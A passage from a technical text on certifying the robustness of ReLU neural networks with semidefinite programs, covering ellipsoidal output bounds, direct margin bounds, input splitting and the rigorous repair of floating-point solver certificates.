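The set of values after ReLU can also be flat. A neuron that is inactive on the whole input set always has the value 0, so the values of its layer lie in a hyperplane. If the program's constraints capture this fact, det Q is unbounded and the program has no optimal solution. Deleting such neurons avoids this. A widening layer in which every neuron is active also gives a flat set, but such a layer is affine, so we can merge it with the next one. The same failure can occur at the outputs, where it requires a separate remedy.

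### All layers at once

For the joint program, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, stack the input and all hidden values into one vector v and write the network as

Bv = ReLU(Av + b).

The matrix A contains the weights of the hidden layers, and B selects the hidden values. In the notation used so far, this is z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + u), with A = (U, W) and B = (0, I). The order-1 program already allows for W, so it needs no change. For three hidden layers, the part of N that involves only hidden values has block rows

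(T₁, −½W₂ᵀT₂, 0),
(−½T₂W₂, T₂, −½W₃ᵀT₃),
(0, −½T₃W₃, T₃),

where T_k is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers for the ReLU equations in layer k. Only neighbouring layers share a nonzero block. The input shares one only with the first layer, and the ellipsoid involves only the last.

The program's matrix still has 1 + n₀ + n + K rows, where n now counts the neurons in all hidden layers. The number of possible slope restrictions grows much faster because each one applies to a pair of neurons, and a network with 300 neurons has 44,850 pairs.

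In their experiments, Fazlyab and colleagues lost no accuracy when they removed the slope restrictions between neurons in the same layer. Restrictions between neurons in different layers tightened the bounds considerably, especially in deep networks. Most of these were redundant too, but the paper gives no way to tell in advance which ones matter.

### How bounds loosen with depth

Fazlyab and colleagues measured the effect of depth on random networks with ten inputs and one output. They generated 100 networks for each depth from one to five hidden layers. They let each input coordinate move by up to 0.2 from its original value of 1 and computed upper bounds on the output. The table gives the averages.

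| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Raghunathan and colleagues' SDP | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 |

Mixed-integer programming gives the exact values. Its average running time rose from 0.04 seconds with one layer to 26 seconds with two. There are no exact values for deeper networks. The linear program replaces the graph of each ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains it over the range of the neuron's input.

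DeepSDP's average bound is 5% above the exact average with one layer and 24% above it with two. With more layers, we can only compare the methods with each other. The linear program's bound is 1.6 times DeepSDP's with one layer and 13.7 times with five. DeepSDP's bound rises 87-fold, from 2.52 to 218.8, but part of that rise may be because the true outputs of these random networks also grow with depth. These bounds are in one direction, so they don't show how fast the volume of an ellipsoid would grow.

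A very small network shows how depth alone can loosen a bound. Applying ReLU twice gives the same function as applying it once, since ReLU(ReLU(x)) = ReLU(x). For x in [−5, 1], the true maximum is 1, and the best order-1 bound from the basic constraints is 9/8 for one ReLU. For two, with z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(z₁), it is 25/16:

25/16 − z₂ = (1/10)(5/2 + z₁ − 2z₂)² + (1/240)(10 + 5x − 6z₁)² + (5/48)(1 − x)(x + 5) − ¼z₁(z₁ − x) − ⅖z₂(z₂ − z₁).

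No other multipliers give a tighter bound. The network cannot produce the triples (x, z₁, z₂) = (1.65, 3.05, 2.77) and (−4.15, −1.80, 0.35), rounded to two decimals, but they satisfy the constraints on average, and their average z₂ is 25/16.

*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) uses the same two-ReLU network to explain why the relaxation is usually loose for several layers. It represents each variable as a vector and the constant 1 as a unit vector e. In terms of the averages above, we can think of each vector as a list of the variable's values at the impossible points, and the inner product of two vectors as the average product of their values. A relaxed solution describes a real input only if every vector is parallel to e, since a variable has a single value only when its vector is parallel to e.

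Under the ReLU equation, ‖z‖² equals the inner product of z and a, so z is the projection of a onto some other direction. One ReLU can therefore turn a vector towards e, but this shortens the vector. Two ReLUs can make the same turn in two smaller steps, which shortens the vector less, so the final vector can have a larger component along e.

In this example, interval propagation partly solves the problem by showing that z₁ is never negative. The second neuron is therefore always active, so z₂ = z₁ and the bound returns to 9/8. In a trained network, many neurons in later layers switch between active and inactive, so this solution doesn't work for them.

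### When the relaxation is exact

Zhang's exactness theorems concern the smallest change to an input x̂ that brings the last hidden layer's values within distance ρ of a target ẑ. The SDP gives a lower bound on the size of this change. For a single neuron with ẑ = 1, the bound is loose if and only if x̂ ≤ 0 and 1/(1 + |x̂|) ≤ ρ < 1. If x̂ = −1, for example, it is loose when ½ ≤ ρ < 1.

For one hidden layer, Zhang proves that the bound is exact in two cases. In the first, which is trivial, the original input already meets the target. In the second, every entry of ẑ is positive, ρ is small compared with the smallest entry, and Wx̂ is not too far from ẑ. The limits on ρ and on the distance between Wx̂ and ẑ depend on (WWᵀ)⁻¹, so the second case requires a layer with no more neurons than inputs.

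In experiments on MNIST, Zhang solved 1,000 instances for each setting of a convolutional network, and counted a solution as exact if its matrix was numerically of rank one. The success rate reached 100% with one layer and was 0% with two or more. A bound that is 1% too low also counts as a failure, so these rates don't measure the size of the gap. The solver used for this network also isn't guaranteed to find a rank-one solution when one exists, although in Zhang's experience it consistently did.

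Azuma and colleagues study bounds on the outputs of networks with one hidden layer, which is closer to the problem here. Their results for single neurons and boxes are restrictive, but their Theorem 5.6, which covers L2 balls, has no condition on the weights or the centre of the ball. The theorem cannot be right as stated, because it fails for a single ReLU on the interval [−5, 1], a one-dimensional ball with centre −2 and radius 3. The maximum output there is 1, but the relaxation gives 9/8. Their single-neuron theorem excludes this case through its condition on the interval's midpoint. The proof for balls seems to go wrong where it changes a solution but keeps fixed certain coefficients that depend on that solution.

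None of these results is about ellipsoids, and exact bounds in fixed directions don't imply a tight ellipsoid. In the running example, the basic constraints include y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0, and the certificate above proves y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. The intersection of these three half-spaces is exactly the triangle around the L-shaped set. But the best ellipse that the same constraints can certify at order 1 is the unit disk, which has 2.6 times the area of the Löwner ellipse.

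### Better neuron bounds and coupling in blocks

*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* combines the two approaches. It goes through the network one layer at a time to find bounds on the neurons, and then uses these bounds in a joint program for the outputs. At each hidden layer, it takes these steps:

1. Choose a set of directions and solve one SDP for each, to bound the layer's values in that direction. Together, the bounds define a polytope.
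2. Minimize and maximize each next-layer neuron's input over this polytope, using linear programs.
3. Keep the tighter of these bounds and the ones from interval propagation, and remove any neurons that turn out to be stable.

The directions must include the positive and negative directions along each neuron's axis. The paper also suggests the directions that the next weight matrix stretches most, and sums and differences of pairs of neurons. Unlike an ellipsoid, the polytope can gain detail from added directions, but each one requires solving another SDP.

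The paper tests this on ACAS Xu, a standard set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The final program uses products of constraints within blocks of at most ten neurons. The table compares it with simpler versions and with three other tools. NNV and CORA propagate sets through the layers, while α-CROWN propagates linear bounds and optimizes them.

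| Method | Average width, first output | Range of average widths, all five outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks and polytope bounds | 93.1 | 75.5–93.1 |
| Blocks and interval bounds | 128.2 | 107.9–128.2 |
| Basic and interval constraints only | 182.2 | 150.0–182.2 |
| NNV | 332.0 | 255.9–332.0 |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 288.4–373.3 |
| CORA | 5,241.5 | 4,454.8–5,241.5 |

For the first output, coupling neurons in blocks makes the interval 30% narrower, and the better neuron bounds reduce it by another 27%. Fazlyab and colleagues saw no benefit from coupling neurons within a layer, but they used slope restrictions. Each slope restriction is only the sum of two of the products used here.

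The neuron bounds matter most in the later layers, where interval propagation gives its loosest bounds. On average, the polytopes narrowed the neurons' ranges by 39.3% in the fifth hidden layer and 61.9% in the sixth. Adding directions for pairs of neurons raised the reduction in the deepest layer to about 96–98%. The bounds are also useful outside the SDP. Giving them to α-CROWN narrowed its output intervals by about 33%.

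This accuracy takes a lot of computation. One bound on one output took about 8.3 seconds with the basic and interval constraints, 239 seconds with blocks, and 258 seconds with blocks and polytope bounds, not counting the time to compute the polytopes. A network needs ten such bounds, which take about 43 minutes with the best version, compared with 3.1 seconds for α-CROWN. The paper's intervals are the narrowest of the six, but it doesn't give the exact output ranges, so we can't tell how close the intervals are to them.

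### Splitting the input set

We can also divide X into smaller parts and solve a separate program for each. The worst bound over all the parts is a valid bound for X, as Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) show in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*. For linear programs and networks with one hidden layer, they prove that this bound is never looser than the bound without splitting. They also prove that splitting tightens the semidefinite relaxation.

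For boxes, it is easy to see why an SDP cannot get worse. The constraint for a smaller interval implies the constraint for a larger one, using a constant multiplier. For example,

1 − x² = 2x(1 − x) + (1 − x)²,

so the constraint for [0, 1] implies the one for [−1, 1]. Any ellipsoid that we can certify for the whole box is therefore also available for each part, as long as the neuron bounds are at least as tight.

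The best places to cut are where neurons switch on or off. If we split [−5, 1] at 0, the ReLU is inactive on one part and active on the other, and the larger of the two bounds is exactly 1. This also works for two ReLUs in a row. Anderson and colleagues prove that if we cut a one-layer network's input set at the switching point of every neuron, the linear program is exact. Because n neurons can produce 2ⁿ parts (about 1.5 × 10²⁶ for 87 neurons), they also study cuts into just two parts. Finding the cut that most reduces the linear program's error is NP-hard, so they choose the neuron whose cut minimizes a worst-case bound on the error.

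After splitting, we have several ellipsoids whose union contains f(X). To prove robustness, we test the margins on each ellipsoid separately, and the proof succeeds if every margin is positive on every one. This can work even when no single ellipsoid is good enough. Take the toy network with 0.2 added to its second score. Its true margin is at least 0.2, but even the Löwner ellipse fails to prove that it is positive. If we split the inputs at x = 0, the output set becomes two straight segments. We can enclose each in a very thin ellipse on which the margin stays as close to 0.2 as we like. (The segments are flat, so there is no smallest such ellipse, and we have to stop at some positive thickness.)

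If a later step needs a single set, such as the input set for another layer, we can enclose all the ellipsoids in one larger ellipsoid. This loses much of the benefit, because the result can never be smaller than the Löwner ellipsoid of f(X). Carrying the parts through the network separately is better.

We can test the whole input set before choosing any cuts, split it only if the test fails, and repeat this for each part that fails. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* used this recursive splitting with half-space conditions instead of ellipsoids, and verified three standard safety properties for every ACAS Xu network to which they apply. The neuron bounds computed for the whole input set remain valid on every part, so the slow polytope step needs to run only once.

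ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so halving the range of each one divides the input region into 32 parts. Halving each pixel's range in a 784-pixel image would give 2⁷⁸⁴ parts, so splitting is practical for images only with a few well-chosen cuts.

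## Testing whether the predicted class can change

Once we have an outer ellipsoid, we can check whether another class scores higher than the predicted class at any point in it by evaluating one formula for each other class, with no further optimization.

### The test

Let k be the class that the network predicts at x\* (called i\* earlier), let i be a rival, and let a = e_i − e_k, the vector with 1 in position i, −1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Then aᵀy = y_i − y_k is the rival's lead, which is minus the margin. Every point of the ellipsoid is y = −Q⁻¹b + Q⁻¹w for some w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, so

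aᵀy = −aᵀQ⁻¹b + (Q⁻¹a)ᵀw.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the last term is at most ‖Q⁻¹a‖, and it reaches this value when w points along Q⁻¹a and has length 1. The rival's largest lead on the ellipsoid is therefore

δ_i = −aᵀQ⁻¹b + ‖Q⁻¹a‖.

If δ_i is negative for every rival, the predicted class cannot change.

In terms of the centre μ and the shape matrix Σ,

δ_i = μ_i − μ_k + √(Σ_ii + Σ_kk − 2Σ_ik).

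Hashemi and Ruths (2021), in *Generalized Outer Bounds on the Finite Geometric Sum of Ellipsoids*, derive the same square root, √(aᵀΣa), for ellipsoids centred at the origin. It is half the ellipsoid's width in the direction a, measured as a difference between scores. The test succeeds when the margin at the centre is larger than this half-width. A positive Σ_ik makes the test easier to pass, because the difference between two scores varies less when they rise and fall together. Replacing the ellipsoid with a box around it would lose that information and change the half-width to √Σ_ii + √Σ_kk.

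Chen and colleagues draw the test in a plane with the predicted class's score y_k on the horizontal axis and a rival's score y_i on the vertical axis. The ellipsoid projects to an ellipse with centre (μ_k, μ_i), and the rival has the higher score above the diagonal y_i = y_k. So δ_i < 0 exactly when the ellipse lies strictly below the diagonal. With ten classes, this takes nine plots, one for each rival. The ellipse's shape matrix consists of the entries of Σ in rows and columns k and i. Taking those entries from Q² = Σ⁻¹ instead gives the inverse shape matrix of a slice through the ellipsoid's centre, which may stay below the diagonal even when the projected ellipse crosses it.

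The example uses the first test image in MNIST, a 7, with 3 as the rival class and ε = 0.1. The ellipse lies below the diagonal for the L2 ball but crosses it for the L∞ ball. In the L∞ case, an attack algorithm finds inputs whose outputs actually lie above the diagonal.

### A failed test proves nothing

Chen and colleagues first state the test correctly, but then write twice that the network is ε-robust "if and only if" the projected ellipses lie below their diagonals. Only the "if" is true, because an ellipse can cross the diagonal in a region that contains no outputs. Their experiment includes such cases. For L∞ balls of radius 0.05, bounding the margins directly proved robustness for 24 of 100 images, while the ellipsoid test proved it for none.

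The running example shows how this happens. If we add a constant c (here a single number, not the whole bias vector) to its first score, the scores become c + ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the margin of class 1 over class 2 is c + x. The minimum margin over [−1, 1] is c − 1, so the network is robust exactly when c exceeds 1.

Adding c moves an enclosing ellipse to the right without changing its shape, so the test succeeds when c exceeds the largest value of y₂ − y₁ on the original ellipse. The Löwner ellipse has centre (⅓, ⅓), and Σ has rows (4/9, −2/9) and (−2/9, 4/9). The centre's coordinates cancel in y₂ − y₁, so the threshold is √(4/9 + 4/9 + 4/9) = 2/√3, or about 1.155. The unit disk is the best ellipse that the basic constraints can certify at order 1. Its Σ is the identity, so its threshold is √2, or about 1.414.

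If c = 1.1, the network is robust but both ellipses fail the test. The worst point on the Löwner ellipse, before the shift, is about (−0.24, 0.91). The network cannot produce it, because ReLU(x) is never negative.

Bounding the margin without an ellipse gives the exact threshold, using the same basic constraints and constant multipliers:

1 − (y₂ − y₁) = ½(1 + y₁ − y₂)² + ½[1 − (y₁ − y₂)²].

The right side is a square plus half the constraint on x, so the rival's lead before the shift is at most 1.

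The disk's threshold is 0.414 too high. Of this, 0.155 would remain even if we computed the least-volume ellipse exactly, and the other 0.259 arises because the relaxation cannot certify that ellipse. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, similarly divide the loss in methods that carry linear bounds through a network. They call the loss from enclosing a layer's possible values in a simpler set geometric, and the loss from the linear bounds on ReLU over that set functional. The margin test adds no functional loss of its own, because δ_i is the exact maximum of a linear function.

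An enclosing ellipsoid can be far too wide in directions where the true set is narrow. In their analysis of geometric loss, they replace an ellipsoid with tilted axes with one whose axes follow the coordinates. In the worst direction, the replacement is wider by a factor of the condition number of a rescaled weight matrix, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. If that direction is close to a margin direction, a classifier with steady margins can still fail the test.

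### Bounding the margin directly

A direct margin bound is the smallest number d for which we can find a certificate

d − aᵀ(Cz + c) = r(x, z) + weighted constraints,

with the same types of multipliers as before (c is the bias vector again). If d is negative for every rival, the network is robust. Raghunathan and colleagues solve the dual form of this program once per rival. The formula in Chen and colleagues leaves out the constant c_i − c_k, which we have to add back unless the two biases are equal.

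*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) distinguishes the same two approaches for neural controllers. One computes the reachable set and then checks whether it satisfies the property, and the other encodes the property in extra layers at the end of the network. For a classifier, the extra layer only has to subtract one class's score from another's.

With the same constraints and the same order, the direct bound is never looser than the ellipsoid's. To prove this, let w = Qy + b and g = Q⁻¹a, and suppose that 1 − ‖w‖² = r + G is the ellipsoid's certificate, where G stands for the weighted constraints. Then

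δ_i − aᵀy = ‖g‖ − gᵀw = ½‖g‖(1 − ‖w‖²) + ½‖g‖ · ‖w − g/‖g‖‖².

Replacing 1 − ‖w‖² by r + G turns the right side into a direct certificate for the bound δ_i. The direct program can therefore always match the bound from the ellipsoid, and may give a tighter one.

For a single rival, some ellipsoid comes as close to the direct bound as we like. Suppose that a direct certificate proves aᵀy ≤ d, and let ‖Q₀y + b₀‖ ≤ 1 be any ellipsoid that the program can certify. For a small t > 0, the inequality

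(d − aᵀy) + t(1 − ‖Q₀y + b₀‖²) ≥ 0

describes a much larger ellipsoid. Adding the two certificates proves that it contains the output set, and aᵀy is at most d + t on it. So with one rival, the whole loss comes from asking for the least volume, and a different choice of ellipsoid can avoid it.

The loss is larger for the rewired network, whose second neuron is ReLU(−x). Its order-1 ellipse, y₁² + y₁y₂ + y₂² ≤ 9/8, has the threshold 3/√2, or about 2.12. The direct bound is still exact:

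1 − (y₂ − y₁) = y₁ + ½(1 − y₂)² + ½(x + y₂)² + ½(1 − x²) − y₂(y₂ + x).

### What to minimize instead of volume

An ellipsoid can have a small volume and still extend far in a margin direction. Hashemi and Ruths warn that minimum-volume ellipsoids can be highly eccentric, and they prefer to minimize the trace of Σ. We can also minimize only the longest axis by requiring Q ⪰ λI and maximizing λ instead of the log det term. The longest semi-axis is then at most 1/λ.

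The table compares the ellipses that these objectives select around the L-shaped output set, assuming that we can compute each of them exactly.

| Objective | Centre | Area | Proves robustness when c exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least volume | (⅓, ⅓) | 1.209 | 1.155 |
| Least trace | (⅜, ⅜) | 1.250 | 1.061 |
| Shortest longest axis | (½, ½) | 1.571 | 1 |

The last ellipse is a disk of radius 1/√2. It has 30% more area than the Löwner ellipse, but its threshold is exact. Order 1 can certify it once we add the interval constraint on h₁ and the slope restriction:

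1 − ‖Qy + b‖² = 2[y₁(1 − y₁) + y₂(1 − y₂)].

This ranking is specific to the example. The longest axis, like the trace, depends on the scale of each score, and neither objective includes the margins.

*Ellipsoidal constrained state estimation in presence of bounded disturbances* (2020) notes that one can minimize a weighted trace, tr(CPCᵀ), where P is the shape matrix and C is any matrix of suitable width. If C is the matrix A whose rows are the vectors aᵀ of the K − 1 rival classes, and P is Σ, this trace is tr(AΣAᵀ), the sum of the ellipsoid's squared half-widths in the margin directions.

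Taken alone, this objective may have no minimum. In the running example, the basic constraints certify the ellipse

(1 − β)(y₁ − y₂)² + β(y₁ + y₂)² ≤ 1

at order 1 for every β between 0 and 1, because 1 minus the left side equals [1 − (y₁ − y₂)²] − 4βy₁y₂. The threshold is 1/√(1 − β). For β = ½ the ellipse is the unit disk. For β = 0.1, the threshold falls to 1.054 while the area grows from 3.14 to 5.24. As β approaches 0, the threshold approaches 1 and the ellipse becomes infinitely long. In practice we would keep some weight on the volume or limit the length of the axes.

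We can also compute several ellipsoids with different objectives. *Set-Membership Information Fusion for Multisensor Nonlinear Dynamic Systems* (2017) computes one ellipsoid for each coordinate, squashed along that coordinate, and intersects them. *Self-Triggered Output-Feedback Control of LTI Systems Subject to Disturbances and Noise* (2020) combines ellipsoids that fit tightly in different directions. Since every ellipsoid contains all the outputs, we can rule out a rival as soon as its δ_i is negative on one of them, without computing the intersection.

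### One ellipsoid for all rivals

Adding the same number to all the scores doesn't change any margin, but an ellipsoid in the space of scores also has to bound movement in that direction. We can avoid this by enclosing the K − 1 differences y_i − y_k instead. We subtract row k of C from the other rows and entry k of the bias vector from the other entries, and leave the rest of the program unchanged. For ten classes, this reduces the number of unknowns in Q and b from 65 to 54.

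With two classes, the ellipsoid becomes an interval. For the running example at order 1, the interval is [−1, 1], the exact range of y₂ − y₁, so the threshold is 1. If the second neuron is ReLU(−x), the shortest interval is [−2, 2], and the threshold improves only from 2.12 to 2. Taking differences removes an irrelevant direction, but the program still has to bound a square. The impossible combinations (x, y₁, y₂) = (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), with differences −2 and 2, satisfy the basic constraints on average.

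When there are several rivals, the shape of an ellipsoid causes a loss that no objective can remove. Take three classes with scores −ReLU(x), −ReLU(−x) and c, where c is again a number. The margins of the third class are c + ReLU(x) and c + ReLU(−x), so the network is robust whenever c > 0. Direct bounds prove this immediately, because z ≥ 0 is one of the basic constraints. (The third score is constant, so the output set is flat and an ellipsoid program has to use the differences.)

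The two margins trace the L-shaped set, shifted by c along both axes. An enclosing ellipse proves robustness only if, before the shift, it extends less than c beyond each axis. The Löwner ellipse extends ⅓ beyond both axes, and the disk of radius 1/√2 extends 0.207. Every enclosing ellipse extends at least ⅛ beyond at least one axis, although very long ones can come as close to ⅛ as we like.

To see why, suppose that an ellipse around the L extends at most θ beyond each axis, and let u = y₁ + θ and v = y₂ + θ. We can enlarge the ellipse until it touches both lines u = 0 and v = 0. Every point of it then satisfies

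|α√u − β√v| ≤ 1 ≤ α√u + β√v

for some positive α and β. At the corner of the L, this gives (α + β)√θ ≥ 1. At the two ends, it gives α√(1 + θ) − β√θ ≤ 1 and β√(1 + θ) − α√θ ≤ 1. Adding these two inequalities and using the one from the corner gives √(1 + θ) ≤ 3√θ, so θ ≥ ⅛.

Solving one program per rival class avoids this loss, but a problem with ten classes needs up to nine programs. We can stop at the first failure, or run all nine in parallel. We can also compute one ellipsoid first, then bound the margin directly only for the rivals that the ellipsoid doesn't rule out.

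### When an ellipsoid is worth its loss

If the only question is whether the predicted class can change, direct bounds are better whenever we have enough compute to solve one program per rival class. An ellipsoid is more useful when we have many linear questions about the same outputs. For example, to find which pairs of ten classes always keep the same order, we may need to check two possible orders for each of 45 pairs. Fazlyab and colleagues need a separate matrix inequality for each linear condition, so this could take 90 programs. With an ellipsoid, we solve one program and evaluate the formula 90 times.

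*Finding Minimum Volume Circumscribing Ellipsoids Using Generalized Copositive Programming* (Mittal and Hanasusanto, 2018) describes the same trade-off between speed and accuracy for linear systems that evolve over time. Testing whether the system can reach a given state requires solving a feasibility problem for each state. Checking whether the state lies in an outer ellipsoid is much faster, but wrongly identifies unreachable states inside the ellipsoid as reachable.

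The ellipsoid also helps when we don't know in advance which conditions on the outputs we will need to check. A user may decide later that confusing two classes is harmless, or that one score must lead by at least 0.5. A polytope would need faces in enough directions to cover every such condition, and *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) notes that accurate polyhedral approximations are possible only in low dimensions.

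The bound on the outputs can also serve as the input set for another system, such as a controller or a second network. An ellipsoid adds only one constraint to the next program, while a polytope can add many. Fazlyab and colleagues still used polytopes in their own control experiment, in which a network with two hidden layers steered a two-dimensional system. They bounded the states one step ahead, used that bound as the next input set, and repeated this for four steps.

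### Finding the largest certified ε

To find the largest ε for which the test succeeds, we can keep a lower limit at which it succeeded and an upper limit at which it failed, and repeatedly test the midpoint. Ten tests narrow the range by a factor of 1,024. An attack that finds a misclassified input gives a good initial upper limit. Whenever ε exceeds the radius of the ball for which we computed the neuron bounds, we have to recompute them, because they may not hold on the larger ball.

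*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, 2026) uses a golden-section search for a similar problem. The search scales a box of starting states by a factor ρ between 0 and 1 to find the largest ρ for which an outer bound on the next states stays inside a target. Because the search may take many queries, the paper also proposes sampling the box to guess the answer and then verifying only the guess. If verification fails, the guess becomes the new starting box.

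For direct bounds, if the neuron bounds never loosen as the ball shrinks, a certificate for one ball also works for every smaller ball, so the midpoint search finds the largest certifiable ε to any accuracy. The test on a least-volume (Löwner) ellipsoid has no such guarantee, because a smaller set can have a Löwner ellipsoid that reaches further in some direction. For example, the Löwner ellipse of the unit square [0, 1]² is the disk of radius 1/√2, on which y₂ − y₁ is at most 1. Cutting off the corner (1, 1) leaves the triangle with vertices (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and on its Löwner ellipse y₂ − y₁ reaches 1.155. Every ε that passes is still valid, but the search may miss a larger one.

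Direct bounds also allow us to skip the search and make ε² an unknown in the program. For an L∞ ball, we look for an identity

Σ s_j(x_j − x\*_j)² − ε² = r(x, z) + t · aᵀy + weighted ReLU constraints,

where t and the s_j are nonnegative and the s_j add up to 1. If the rival ties or wins, aᵀy ≥ 0, so the weighted average of the squared changes is at least ε². Some coordinate must then have changed by at least ε. Since ε² appears linearly, one SDP per rival finds its largest certifiable value. For an L2 ball, we set every s_j to 1.

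In the running example with 0 < c ≤ 1, the identity is

x² − c² = (x + c)² + 2c(−x − c),

where −x − c is the rival's lead. It proves that class 2 cannot tie or win unless |x| ≥ c, which is exact. The Löwner ellipse would certify only radii below 0.866c, and the order-1 disk only radii below 0.707c. The limit c ≤ 1 is needed because the example treats its second neuron as always active, which is true only for x ≥ −1. In general, if the program uses stable neurons or interval constraints, its answer is valid only up to the radius for which we proved them.

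## Checking that the solver's answer is a valid proof

A certificate proves containment only if the remainder matrix R is exactly positive semidefinite and the inequalities' multipliers are exactly nonnegative. But a solver uses floating-point arithmetic and stops when the violations fall below a tolerance such as 10⁻⁸. Small violations are normal because R is singular at the best ellipsoid (if R were positive definite, a slightly larger Q would still be feasible). R's smallest eigenvalue should therefore be 0, and rounding easily makes it negative.

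A solver's status message doesn't show whether its answer is valid. In *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, Jansson, Chaykin and Keil ran the solver SDPT3 on six versions of a small SDP. One version had contradictory constraints, but SDPT3 reported normal termination and an optimal value of 28.2. Of their 85 benchmark problems, 32 were ill-posed, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to the data can make the problem infeasible. SDPT3 gave no warning on 27 of those 32.

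### Repairing the certificate

Turning the solver's answer into a valid certificate takes five steps and doesn't require knowing whether the solver found the best ellipsoid.

1. Take Q, b and the multipliers from the solver's output and treat these floating-point numbers as exact. Make Q symmetric and check that it is positive definite. Discard the solver's own version of R.
2. Set every negative s_j, ν_i and η_i to zero. The τ_i can stay as they are, because they multiply equations.
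3. Recompute R = eeᵀ − FFᵀ − N in interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by an interval that must contain the exact value.
4. Find a number λ that is provably no larger than the smallest eigenvalue of R. If λ ≥ 0, the certificate is valid.
5. If λ < 0, find a bound B on ‖v‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖z‖² + 1 that holds for every x in X and the hidden values z it produces. Let ρ = |λ|B, and divide Q and b by √(1 + ρ).

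The last step works because r(x, z) = vᵀRv ≥ λ‖v‖² ≥ −ρ for every x and z that can occur together in the network. All the other terms in the certificate are nonnegative, so 1 − ‖Qy + b‖² ≥ −ρ, which means ‖Qy + b‖² ≤ 1 + ρ. The enlarged ellipsoid has the same centre, and each semi-axis is √(1 + ρ) times as long. For a direct margin bound, we add ρ to d instead.

Jansson and colleagues use the same idea to correct the optimal value of a general SDP. The matrix of unknowns in a general SDP can have many large eigenvalues, so their correction is larger by a factor equal to the number of rows in that matrix. Here the matrix is vvᵀ, which has only one nonzero eigenvalue.

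If we first shift and scale every input and hidden variable to lie in [−1, 1], B is at most the number of rows of R. This bound is 872 for the monDEQ with 784 inputs and 87 hidden neurons. With λ = −10⁻⁸, ρ is below 10⁻⁵ and the semi-axes grow by less than 0.0005%.

Step 4 needs a rigorous eigenvalue bound, which an ordinary eigenvalue routine does not provide. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (Jansson, 2007) uses Weyl's theorem, which implies that adding a symmetric matrix E to another changes each eigenvalue by at most ‖E‖. We compute approximate eigenvectors P and eigenvalues Λ in ordinary arithmetic, then bound E = R − PΛPᵀ in interval arithmetic. The largest row sum of |E| is an upper bound on ‖E‖. Jansson's short program ignores that the computed eigenvectors are not exactly orthogonal, so the eigenvalues of PΛPᵀ differ slightly from the entries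 of Λ. A theorem of Ostrowski shows that they differ by factors between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of PᵀP, which we can bound in the same way.

A Cholesky factorization can give a rigorous lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's matrix R. *Improving the semidefinite programming bound for the kissing number* (2016) searches for a large λ for which R − λI has an approximate Cholesky factorization LLᵀ. Since LLᵀ is positive semidefinite whatever rounding errors L contains, we only need to bound the error E = R − λI − LLᵀ. The smallest eigenvalue of R is then at least λ − ‖E‖.

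At higher orders, the Gram matrix of r is a separate unknown, so the coefficients on the two sides of the identity may also fail to match exactly. If all variables lie in [−1, 1], no monomial exceeds 1 in size, and we can account for the mismatches by adding their absolute values to ρ. A proof assistant can also check such certificates. *Certified Roundoff Error Bounds Using Semidefinite Programming* (2015) produces sum-of-squares certificates for rounding errors in programs and verifies them in Coq.

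### A worked repair

For the running example at order 1, the exact answer is the unit disk, with s = 1, τ = −2 and R = 0. Suppose that a solver with a very loose tolerance returns

Q = 1.001 I,  b = 0,  s = 0.999,  τ = −2.002,  η = −0.0004,  ν = 0.

We set η to zero. In the variables v = (y₁, y₂, 1), R then has rows (−0.003001, 0.002, 0), (0.002, −0.003001, 0) and (0, 0, 0.001). Its eigenvalues are −0.005001, −0.001001 and 0.001, so λ = −0.005001. Both outputs lie in [0, 1], so B = 3 and ρ = 0.015003.

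The solver's disk has radius 1/1.001, or about 0.999, so it excludes the true outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dividing Q by √1.015003 gives a disk of radius 1.0065, which contains every output. This radius is 0.65% larger than the ideal radius of 1, but the excess would be negligible with errors of 10⁻⁸.

### Flat output sets

The program has no optimal solution if the output matrix C has rank less than the number of classes K. In that case, some unit vector n satisfies nᵀC = 0. Replacing Q by Q + tnnᵀ and b by b − t(nᵀc)n leaves QC and Qc + b unchanged, so F and R stay the same for every t. But the determinant of Q + tnnᵀ grows without limit as t increases.

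The solver may then report that the problem is unbounded, or it may return a Q with one very large eigenvalue. This can happen even when the last hidden layer is wide, if too few of its neurons are ever active on X, so we should delete those that are never active before computing the rank.

The remedy is to project to the range of C. Let k be the rank of C, and write C = VG, where V has k orthonormal columns. We run the same program for the k-dimensional vector w = Gz, which gives an ellipsoid ‖Q_w w + b_w‖ ≤ 1. Since y = Vw + c, a rival's largest lead is

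δ_i = aᵀc − (Vᵀa)ᵀQ_w⁻¹b_w + ‖Q_w⁻¹Vᵀa‖.

In floating point, C − VG is not exactly zero, so we add ‖aᵀ(C − VG)‖ times a bound on ‖z‖.

Training can also make the output set nearly flat. The gradients of the usual cross-entropy loss leave the sum of the rows of C unchanged, but weight decay shrinks that sum towards zero, so the ten scores have an almost constant total. Enclosing the score differences instead of the scores removes the flat direction.

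### Poor scaling and missing neuron bounds

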